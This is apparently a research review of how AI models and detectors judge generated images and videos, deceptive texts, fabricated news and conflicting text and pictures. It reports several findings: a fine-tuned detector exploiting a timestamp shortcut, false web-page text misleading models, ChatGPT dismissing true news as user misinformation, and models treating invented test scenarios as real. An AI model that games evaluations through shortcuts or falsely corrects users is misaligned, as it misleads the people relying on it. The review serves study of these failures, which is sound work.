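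### Thirty-six systems on the same images

VendorBench-100, from July 2026, gave the same 100 still images to five commercial services, seven general models and 24 open-source detectors. Deshmukh and colleagues chose difficult images. The 79 fakes include face swaps, frames from generated videos, and real photographs in which Samsung's editing software had changed a small area. The 21 real images are selfies, portraits and casual snapshots. The researchers ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is high only when a system does well on both real and fake images.

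Here are nine of the 36. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the published rates with the usual correction for small counts. A positive c means a tendency to answer "real".

| System | Fakes called fake | Real images called real | MCC | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Defend (commercial) | 98.7% | 85.7% | 0.876 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 83.5% | 90.5% | 0.646 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
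| Gemini (general) | 51.9% | 95.2% | 0.389 | 1.5 | +0.7 |
| TruthScan (commercial) | 35.4% | 100% | 0.322 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (general) | 35.4% | 100% | 0.322 | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| Hive (commercial) | 30.4% | 100% | 0.290 | 1.5 | +1.3 |
| ntire2026_deepfake (open-source) | 54.4% | 81.0% | 0.289 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| GPT (general) | 22.8% | 90.5% | 0.135 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | 89.9% | 0% | −0.152 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

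Six of the seven general models tended to label images "real", while GLM-5.2 tended just as strongly to label them "fake". But three of the five commercial services also favoured "real", passing every real image and missing at least 64% of the fakes, so this tendency is weak evidence of a fault specific to general models. The companies may have chosen cautious thresholds for flagging fakes because customers who handle mostly genuine pictures would otherwise see many false alarms.

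Systems built to detect fakes did not always score well either. The median MCC was 0.322 for the commercial services, 0.199 for the general models and 0.062 for the open-source detectors. Sixteen of the 24 open-source detectors scored below the median general model. Some open-source detectors could separate real from fake better than their verdicts showed. DRCT, a detector trained with reconstructed images, had a ROC-AUC of 87%, where 50% is chance. No general model matched that, but at the standard cut-off DRCT caught only 35% of the fakes.

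The test is too small to rank systems with similar scores. Gemini's 51.9% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and a system that correctly labeled all 21 real images could still wrongly flag up to about 13% of real images in general. Each system judged the images once, so the scores don't show how much its answers vary between runs. Deshmukh and colleagues picked the images by hand. Seventy-eight of the images are no more than 256 pixels on their longer side, which removes much of the detail that forensic detectors use. The researchers collected some of the general models' answers through the programming interface and others through a web browser, and their leaderboard lists GPT and Gemini without version numbers. They describe the collection as a stress test rather than an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.

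### Detectors and newer generators

Many open-source detectors probably did badly because their training images came from older generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on images from many generators. B-Free scored 98.9 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, but 72.1 on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2 on those from GPT-Image-1.5. DeFake's score fell much less, from 80.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 75.3 on GPT-Image-2.

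Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tested what retraining can fix. Their collection has 1.43 million images, with fakes from 42 generators. For each fake, one model described a real picture, another turned the description into a prompt, and an image generator made a picture from it. Real and fake images therefore show similar subjects, so a detector can't succeed by learning that castles, for example, are usually fake.

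On the hardest images in the collection, a reconstruction detector called DIRE had a ROC-AUC of 48% as downloaded and 87% after training on other REALIS images. But on the easier validation images, the retrained version's ROC-AUC fell from 98% to 80% after compression, blurring or other processing. On the hardest images after such processing, the best conventional detector without retraining reached 55% and the best retrained one reached 75%. Gushchin and colleagues report that most of the loss came from false alarms on genuine photographs. Ordinary handling of a picture online can thus make a detector more likely to call it fake, which is the opposite of the error that most systems made on VendorBench-100.

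### Portraits

The strongest results for general models come from portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested 19 models on 66 real photographs and 132 generated portraits of the same people. A group of 1,667 adults had already judged these pictures. Like the adults, each model saw four labelled examples and then judged one picture at a time.

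The 14 models tested in June 2026 did no better than adults in their twenties, whose balanced accuracy averaged 88.5%. Two models released in July had a higher d′ than the young adults, which means they were better at distinguishing real images from generated ones, apart from any bias toward one answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.1, compared with about 2.4 for the young adults, and a balanced accuracy of 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.4 and caught every generated portrait, but it also called 23% of the real photographs AI-generated, which lowered its balanced accuracy to 88.6%, about the same as the young adults'. It would have gained more from a higher threshold for calling an image AI-generated than from better perception.

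People of every age had criteria close to zero, while the models ranged from −1.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama leaned towards "real" both on this test and on VendorBench-100, where it caught 16.5% of the fakes and labelled every real image correctly. Claude's lean differed between the two tests.

The verdicts were also unstable. The researchers ran each model six times, mostly with different labelled examples, and on average the models changed their answer at least once for 26% of the pictures. Part of that was random variation that would have occurred even with identical prompts. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, changing its answer for 11%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over five runs with varied examples, but fell to 84.5% in one of them.

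ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 generated these portraits in July 2025, a year before the newest models were tested on them. Salamon and colleagues tested six older models on portraits from seven generators, some newer than those two. The models averaged 81% correct in the tests with portraits from Flux.2 Pro, but only 54.5% with those from GPT-Image-1.5 and 50.4% with those from Gemini 3, so a strong score against one generator may not hold against another.

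In a second experiment, Salamon and colleagues showed each model one real and one generated portrait and asked which was fake, so a bias toward answering "real" or "fake" could not affect the score. GPT-5.2 was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% when it judged single images. Gemini 2.5 fell from 62.6% on single images to 45.5% on pairs. When the fake came from Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 was right only 21% of the time, so it usually chose the real photograph as the fake. Changing the threshold for calling an image fake would not correct this, because the model judged the generated faces more convincing than the real ones.

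Both studies took their real photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection that developers widely use in training. Some of the models may have seen these pictures in training, which could make the real ones easier to recognise than photographs the models had never seen.

### Sora videos with and without the logo

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts made 20 videos that promoted false claims and removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool. They asked each chatbot two questions about every video: whether it was real, and whether it was AI-generated. Grok failed 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. NewsGuard doesn't give the versions, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and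 Gemini 3 Flash.

With the logo in place, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. The videos were otherwise the same, so the chatbots must have relied mainly on the logo, although the removal tool may have erased other traces. A chatbot also needs some knowledge to interpret the logo. Grok described one marked video as a segment from "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

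NewsGuard counted refusals as failures because a refusal doesn't tell the user that the video is fake. This is reasonable for measuring how often users get a warning, but the overall failure rates don't show how often a chatbot called a fake video real and how often it declined to judge.

The test also included no real videos. A chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly, and one that gave that answer more often would have scored higher even if it was no better at telling real from fake. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or c, so the results don't show whether the chatbots couldn't tell real videos from fake ones or were strongly biased toward answering "real".

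NewsGuard also combined the results for the two questions. A chatbot that always said "yes" would fail the first question and pass the second, giving it a failure rate of 50%. All three chatbots did worse than that, so a preference for "yes" can't fully explain their failures, but without separate figures we can't tell how much it contributed.

The chatbots seldom warned users of their limits. In 2.5% of the tests, ChatGPT said that it could not detect AI-generated content. Gemini did so in 10% and Grok in 13%. OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot tell whether AI produced a piece of content. GPT-5.2 did much better than chance on portraits, so his statement is too strong if taken literally, but it seems fair as a description of what users can rely on. Gemini recognised all five images that NewsGuard tried from Google's own image generator, which marks its output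 with an invisible watermark.

The problem continued after these versions. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake content, including AI-generated images, before and after it published articles on the claims.

### A detector trained to look closely

*VideoVeritas* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built on a small general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and tests it on MintVid, a collection whose fakes come from nine recent generators, including Sora 2. One subset has over 200 real and fake clips from TikTok, YouTube and Bilibili that viewers can judge using known facts.

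The training has two stages. In the first, a larger Qwen model answers questions about possible flaws in each video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the answers to write a detailed analysis. In the second, the small model learns from pairs of explanations, one marked as better. For videos with subtle visual flaws, the better explanation is Gemini's, and the worse one comes from the small model after the researchers give it the wrong label so that it invents evidence. For videos that contradict known facts, the preference is reversed, because the small model's own reasoning was already good on these. Other pairs keep the explanation fixed and change the video, which teaches the model to base its analysis on the video.

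The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first practises general perception by locating and tracking small objects, and by counting circles, squares and triangles that the researchers inserted into ordinary videos. It then practises judging whether videos are real or fake. The perception exercises raised accuracy on MintVid from 77.8% to 80.9%, although none of them involved telling real videos from fake ones.

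The first column below is the average over MintVid's ten subsets, worked out from the published scores.

| System | MintVid | Sora 2 subset | Fact-based subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoVeritas | 80.9% | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | 63.5% | 91.4% |
| BusterX++ (fine-tuned general model) | 69.0% | 58.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (before training) | 58.9% | 50.8% | 91.9% |
| Skyra-RL (fine-tuned general model) | 53.2% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
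| DeMamba (conventional detector) | 52.2% | 41.4% | 73.3% |

Without training for the task, Gemini 3 Pro beat every detector except VideoVeritas, though its lead over BusterX++ was small. DeMamba scored 88% against Gemini's 79% on videos like those in DeMamba's training data, but fell to about chance on MintVid. General models are strong on videos that a viewer can judge by known facts. The untrained Qwen model was right on 92% of these, but was close to guessing on most subsets.

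In the Sora 2 column, even VideoVeritas was right only about two thirds of the time, so the chatbots NewsGuard tested failed at a task that is also hard for purpose-built systems.

### Videos that start from a real picture

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a still more difficult test, RA-Bench, built from 1,830 real clips of disasters, wars and other public events. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame of a clip and a description, and had them continue the scene, producing 16,056 fakes that each begin with a real frame.

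Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten general models, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. GPT-5.5 labeled over 99% of the real clips as real but detected only 3% to 4% of the fakes, depending on the prompt. It had scored 87% on the portraits, so its performance on one kind of media was a poor predictor of its performance on the other.

GPT-5.5 was also better at telling fake clips from real ones than its verdicts suggested. When Liang and colleagues asked for a numerical rating as well as a verdict, its ratings had a ROC-AUC of 62.1%, compared with 63.6% for Gemini, so the two models were almost equally able to rank fakes above real clips. Gemini caught over half of the fakes and GPT-5.5 almost none because they used different thresholds for calling a clip fake. A better threshold would bring GPT-5.5 roughly level with Gemini, but both models would still be poor at detecting fakes.

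Whether some smaller models leaned toward answering "real" or "fake" depended on how the task was worded. Qwen3.5-4B identified 85% of the fakes when prompted for a simple verdict, but 5.5% when prompted to assess several aspects first.

Specialised detectors did no better. Seven conventional detectors scored ROC-AUCs of 68% to 99% on earlier public datasets, but averaged between 44% and 57% on RA-Bench, depending on the video generator. Although BusterX++ was trained on generated video, it identified only 4% to 9% of the fakes and about 94% of the real clips, so its bias towards answering "real" was almost as strong as GPT-5.5's.

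Skyra, another fine-tuned model, at first seemed better, with a balanced accuracy of about 69%, but it had apparently learned to use timestamps as a shortcut. In its training data, a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was associated with one of the two labels. One version of Skyra caught 34% of the fakes from a certain generator when their lengths varied, but 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy on RA-Bench fell to about 55%.

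The fine-tuned models also caught fewer fakes when the generator was given more real material. With one generator, they caught on average 70.5% of the videos made from text alone, 43% of those made from text and a real first frame, and 28% of those made from text and real first and last frames. The conventional detectors did not show this pattern, and most of them did better when the generator had a real first frame than when it had only text.

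People also had trouble with these videos, recognising 69% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 53% of those from commercial ones. On the 633 fakes that all five reviewers thought were real, Gemini's balanced accuracy was about 55%. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing the videos on social media, the fine-tuned models caught only 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46%.

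## Do models assume that what they are shown is true?

Models do not always assume that what they are shown is true. When researchers ask them whether texts are honest, some classify nearly all of them as honest, others show little bias either way, and changing the prompt can make a model reject most honest texts. There is better evidence that models trust content by default when nobody asks them to judge it, because they then seldom question material they would flag if asked. Most of these studies concern people lying in writing or in recordings, so they are only indirect evidence about how models treat false images.

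### Truth-default theory

People are poor at detecting lies and lean towards belief. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, summarised in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, found that people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies. With "lie" as the signal, those rates give a d′ (the ability to separate lies from truths) of about 0.2 and a criterion c of about +0.2, where a positive value means a lean towards "honest".

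Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, explains this tendency with truth-default theory, which holds that people passively accept what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. His favourite example is experiments where a research assistant poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero. The default serves people well because most communication is honest and doubt takes effort.

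A trigger can be as simple as a researcher asking whether someone is lying. The theory therefore separates the truth-default, in which a person never considers whether someone is lying, from truth bias, in which a person considers it and leans towards "honest". *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* describes the first as a passive judgement and the second as an active one. Asking a model "is this true?" is also a trigger, and nearly all tests of models do this, so they can measure truth bias but not the truth-default.

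Warning people about deception reduces their truth bias without removing it. They catch more lies but also reject more honest statements, and Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. A warning thus changes how readily people judge a statement to be a lie far more than it changes their ability to tell lies from honest statements. Outside the laboratory, people do better when they can check facts, weigh motives or use what they already know. In *Automated Trust*, an essay on AI and misinformation, Levine (2026) calls fact-checking the gold standard for establishing whether information is accurate.

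### The first chatbots

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgements of honesty from people and language models (GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and GPT-4 through the ChatSonic service). The models judged 67% to 99% of the statements true, depending on the prompt, while people judged 59% to 64% true.

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, later repeated the study with newer models and reprinted the earlier rates. In the earlier study, the three chatbots together caught 1% of the lies and accepted almost every truth under a neutral prompt. When the prompt stated what share of the statements were lies, they caught 45% of the lies and accepted 78% of the truths. Their ability to tell lies from truths (d′) was about 0.5 under the first prompt and 0.6 under the second, but their lean toward accepting statements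 (c) fell from +2.6 to +0.5. These figures pool three different models, and rates so close to 0% and 100% give only rough estimates, but the extra information seems to have changed mainly how readily the chatbots called a statement a lie.

Markowitz and Hancock also tested the truth-default itself, by giving GPT-4 deceptive material without asking about honesty. GPT-4 did not suspect deception.

### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

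Barkett and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 100 honest and 100 deceptive hotel reviews, each group split evenly between positive and negative. Every model judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements. In the neutral prompt, the researchers asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In the veracity prompt, they first stated that the text might be deceptive or truthful. In the base-rate prompt, they told the model that half of the texts were deceptive.

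Four of the eight were reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. These are the results under the neutral prompt, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Reviews called true | Lies caught | Truths accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 59% | 75% | 0.90 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 53% | 86% | 1.16 | +0.50 |
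| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 10% | 95% | 0.36 | +1.46 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 94% | 7% | 96% | 0.27 | +1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 10% | 99% | 1.04 | +1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 33% | 92% | 0.97 | +0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 44% | 64% | 0.21 | +0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 52% | 58% | 0.25 | +0.08 |

The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3 show why the share of reviews called true is not enough. Haiku caught 33% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8% of the honest reviews. Since z(0.33) is −0.44 and z(0.08) is −1.41, its d′ is −0.44 + 1.41 = 0.97, and its c is (0.44 + 1.41)/2, or about 0.92. o3 caught 59% of the lies and wrongly flagged 25% of the honest reviews. The z values are 0.23 and −0.67, so its d′ is 0.90 and its c is 0.22.

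With 100 reviews of each kind, each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.4, so these results show no difference in ability between the two models. They differ mainly in how readily they call a review dishonest. o3 caught 26 more lies than Haiku, but it also wrongly accused 17 more honest reviewers.

GPT-4.1 is a more extreme case. It flagged only 11 reviews as deceptive, ten of them correctly, so its accuracy was 54.5%, close to guessing, even though its d′ was about 1. That d′ is a rough figure because it rests on a single false alarm, but the results under the base-rate prompt support it. There, GPT-4.1 correctly flagged 27 deceptive reviews and wrongly flagged three honest ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. DeepSeek V3, by contrast, had only a slight bias but could hardly tell deceptive reviews from honest ones.

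Barkett and colleagues attribute the lopsided results of models such as GPT-4.1 and R1 to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. That explanation fits the task poorly, because the reviews came from strangers and the user expressed no opinion about them.

### Does reasoning remove the lean?

Barkett and colleagues paired each company's reasoning model with a conventional one. On average across the three pairs and three prompts, the reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true and the conventional models called 71% true. They propose that working through a problem in steps makes models less likely to answer "true" by default.

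The individual models don't fit that explanation well. Under the neutral prompt, R1 called 92.5% of the reviews true, against 60% for V3, its conventional counterpart. The average also leaves out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no partner from the same company in the main comparison. Including them reverses the result: the four reasoning models called about 67% of reviews true, and the four conventional ones 64%. Reasoning alone does not remove the lean, and it is hard to tell from so few models whether reasoning reduces it. Barkett and colleagues caution that their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

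They also report that reasoning models remain more trusting than people. That is true of R1 and o4-mini, but under the neutral prompt o3 called fewer texts true than the people in the earlier study, who accepted 64%. (Those people had judged a wider range of material than hotel reviews.)

### How much the prompt matters

The wording of the prompt moved some models much further than others:

| Reviews called true | Neutral prompt | Veracity prompt | Base-rate prompt |
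| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5% | 69% | 74.5% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 95% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 51.5% | 21.5% |

When reminded that the text might be deceptive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 80% of the deceptive reviews, up from 53%, but accepted only 39% of the honest ones, down from 86%. Its d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.6, so the reminder did not make it better at telling the two apart. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was told that half of the reviews were deceptive, it called nearly four fifths of them deceptive and flagged honest and deceptive ones at almost the same rate.

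The same reminder may have helped o3. Its d′ rose from 0.9 to 1.3 and its lean disappeared, though a change of that size could be due to chance.

The prompts differed in their answer options as well as in how much suspicion they expressed. The neutral prompt offered "lying" and "telling the truth", while the others offered "deceptive" and "truthful", so some of the shifts may reflect preferences for particular words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with statements in surveys. In English, the models leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. The study found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

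### What hotel reviews can't show

Tests on hotel reviews measure whether a model can spot lying in text. The reviews contain no pictures, so these tests don't show whether the same model would accept a generated image or a photograph with a false caption. The task also differs from fact-checking, because a review such as "the staff were friendly" contains no claim that a model could look up.

The reviews may not be a good test of lying. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) point out in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that the collection's creators took the honest reviews from genuine sources and commissioned the deceptive ones separately. A judge could therefore do well by recognising where a text came from. The collection also dates from 2011, so the models may have been trained on it. Barkett and colleagues consider that effect negligible but did not test for it.

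Velutharambath and colleagues built collections meant to avoid such clues. Volunteers wrote arguments for a given statement and reported whether they believed it. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was correct. Trained classifiers and general language models that had done well on some older collections performed close to chance on these.

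With a simple prompt, the language models, including the larger ones, called most of the arguments honest. When told to reason step by step, they leaned towards "deceptive" instead, but gained no useful ability to tell honest arguments from deceptive ones.

The models' explanations suggest that they failed partly because they treated factual correctness and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) describes an evaluation in which even advanced models made a related error, often failing to acknowledge that a person can believe something false. In both cases, the models confused what is correct with what somebody believes, which is different from assuming that the content is true.

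Detectors trained to spot lies in text do better on average. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 trained models with an average accuracy of 74.4%. Of Barkett's eight models, only o3 reached that level, with 74.5% under the veracity prompt. However, the trained detectors and Barkett's models were tested on different texts, and if Velutharambath and colleagues are right, some of the detectors' accuracy comes from accidental features of the text collections.

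### A model that disbelieved most people

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found a strong bias in the opposite direction, toward judging that people were lying. They ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people in recordings were lying. It made over 19,000 judgements, some from video with sound and others from audio alone.

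In one comparison, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University article, gives these rates without saying which condition produced them. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, says they came from a short interrogation. The paper's abstract agrees, reporting that the model judged more than three quarters of the people in interrogations about cheating to be liars.

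The rates give a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −1.0. The model was therefore about as good at telling lies from truth as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis but, unlike people, it judged nearly everyone to be lying.

When the same model judged people talking about their feelings towards friends, it called 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.7% of the time. If half of those statements were lies, it caught about 36% of them and accepted about 79% of the truths, which gives a d′ of 0.5 and a c of +0.6. The model therefore leaned towards "honest" in these conversations, whereas it leaned towards "lying" in interrogations. The interrogation setting may have triggered the lean towards "lying", although the studies do not establish that.

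The model was 42.7% accurate on longer interviews, which averaged a little over two minutes, according to Cohen. If half of the speakers were lying, a bias toward one answer could not by itself have pushed accuracy below 50%, so the model must also have misread the evidence. Accuracy fell to 15.9% when lies were as rare as they are in everyday life. People judge these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time, and a program that always answered "honest" would also have done far better than the model. Because so few speakers were lying, the low score mostly reflects how often the model called honest people liars.

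Markowitz and Levine also told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an FBI analyst or a first-year student. Cohen reports that these personas changed how trusting the model was but did not make it meaningfully more accurate.

These results are hard to explain if models have one fixed default. One model leaned in opposite directions on two kinds of recording, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lean reversed on the same reviews when the prompt changed. Results on images vary in a similar way. Six of the seven general models leaned towards "real" on VendorBench-100, but GPT-4o labelled about half of the real posts in XFacta, another misinformation benchmark, as fake. The lean seems to depend on the combination of model, prompt and material, so a developer would have to measure it separately for each use.

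### True news called false

On 3 January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *WIRED* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the search service Perplexity why it had happened. It used the free, default versions of the first three, as Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the capture, but Claude and Gemini did not, according to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

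Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's failure is only partly explained by its training data, which ended in September 2024, before the raid. When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the first failure probably came from the step that decides whether a question needs a search. Perplexity's spokesperson said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation to answer it.

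Correcting a chatbot may not always help. Howling Infinite's blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes an argument in which ChatGPT rejected the user's correction that Maduro had fallen, though this is only one user's anecdote.

ChatGPT and Perplexity did not accept the capture that the user's question presupposed. They answered from out-of-date information and treated the user as misinformed, so their mistake was failing to check their own knowledge, not believing whatever they were told.

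Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how often newer models label real news as fabricated. They showed 975 news passages separately to Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked whether each was fabricated. One in five passages was fabricated, and the genuine news was from 2026, too recent to be in any of the models' training data. The models labeled 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated. The figure for genuine news ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

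The models seem able to tell fabricated articles from real news, although Zhang and Stadie conclude that they can't. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.0, which means the models separated the two well but leaned strongly towards "fabricated". When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The separation may not come from knowledge of events, because a language model wrote the fabricated articles and the models could have recognised its style.

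### When nobody asks

In a closer test of the truth-default from the same study, Zhang and Stadie gave models a set of news passages, including a fabricated article, and asked them to forecast share prices. The prompt did not ask whether the news was real. With a simple forecasting system, the models named the fabricated event as a reason for the forecast in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%. These explanations came from three of the four models that had flagged nearly every fabrication when asked.

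Models from 2026 show this pattern, which truth-default theory describes in people. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models accept everything, because they were prompted to weigh the news for a forecast, not to check it. A model may also have doubts that it leaves out of its explanation. In a more elaborate system, a supervising component compared several agents' forecasts. In 29% of runs, its output mentioned that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage, but the component rarely changed the forecast as a result.

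Models seem much less likely to accept a statement that conflicts with their existing knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a baseline before trying to train models to believe false statements. They put false facts in its instructions and asked it simple questions about them. It used the false fact as its own knowledge in only about 9% of responses. When it did go along with a false fact, its response nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt.

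They also examined the model's internal activations with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when a false fact was present. The model apparently registered the statement as false, at least for facts that it had some basis to judge.

Qwen3-8B was less sceptical about its own situation. Sutradhar and Roger also tried prompts that describe an invented scenario to test whether a model will misbehave, and found that small models often acted as though the scenario were real, even without special training. That behaviour is ambiguous, since a model may give the same answers whether it believes the scenario or is only playing along.

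## Which input do models believe when text and image disagree?

In most of these tests, models favour the text, largely because the answer is written out there, while they have to work out what the image shows. But some models favour the image, and the same model can favour text on one set of questions and images on another. Most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### False text beside a clear picture

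*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 5,500 questions, each answerable from a picture. The pictures were everyday photographs (from the VQAv2 dataset), scanned documents (DocVQA), figures from maths problems (MathVista) and screenshots of web pages whose brand the model had to name. The researchers added text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or was irrelevant. For the web pages, the false text was page code containing another company's name, a trick that phishing sites use. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

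These are the accuracies of five of the models, first with the picture alone and then with false text beside it:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths | Web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% → 68.2% | 87.0% → 84.6% | 56.3% → 49.3% | 90.2% → 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 70.8% | 85.0% → 73.6% | 58.9% → 41.2% | 88.7% → 89.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 50.8% | 90.5% → 57.5% | 55.4% → 28.9% | 89.7% → 86.5% |
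| Molmo-7B | 76.3% → 49.3% | 74.0% → 38.4% | 44.9% → 32.9% | 87.4% → 41.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% → 28.7% | 53.6% → 10.0% | 35.8% → 19.7% | 78.6% → 55.3% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B better than Claude Sonnet, which lost almost no accuracy outside the maths problems. Ideally, a model would follow accurate text and ignore false text. When the text and a photograph pointed to different answers and LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose one of the two, it followed accurate text 86.3% of the time and false text 85.5% of the time. The 34-billion-parameter version followed false text 68% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than accurate text.

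Telling a model which source to use had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the text's answer in 16.8% of conflicts when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Irrelevant passages did more harm when they seemed related to the question. Putting the text before the picture also made Phi-3.5, another small model, follow the text more often. Models tended to follow whichever source produced higher confidence when presented alone. When neither source produced higher confidence, they often gave an answer that matched neither.

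Fine-tuning helped much more than instructions. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included accurate, false and irrelevant text raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 71.3% when the text beside a photograph was false, and lowered it from 92.3% to 87.6% when the text was accurate. The model seems to have learned something about when to rely on text, because the drop would probably have been much larger if it had only learned to rely less on all text.

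Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from an imbalance in training data. Developers usually build a multimodal model on top of a language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text, and then train it on a much smaller number of image-text examples. Suppose the training data contain N text examples and M image-text examples. The researchers derive upper limits on the model's expected error for each kind of input. Both limits include a "cross-modal error", ε, but its share differs:

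Text: M/(N + M) × ε

Image and text: N/(N + M) × ε

With nine text examples for every image-text example, the error limit for text includes a tenth of ε, and the limit for image-text input includes nine tenths. This could leave a model less reliable with images than with text. But the limits only cap the error, and a model that is worse at reading images does not necessarily prefer text when the two conflict. The explanation also does not easily account for models that favour the image, since developers built those on language models too.

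### Models that favour the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the picture, because they tended to report the picture instead.

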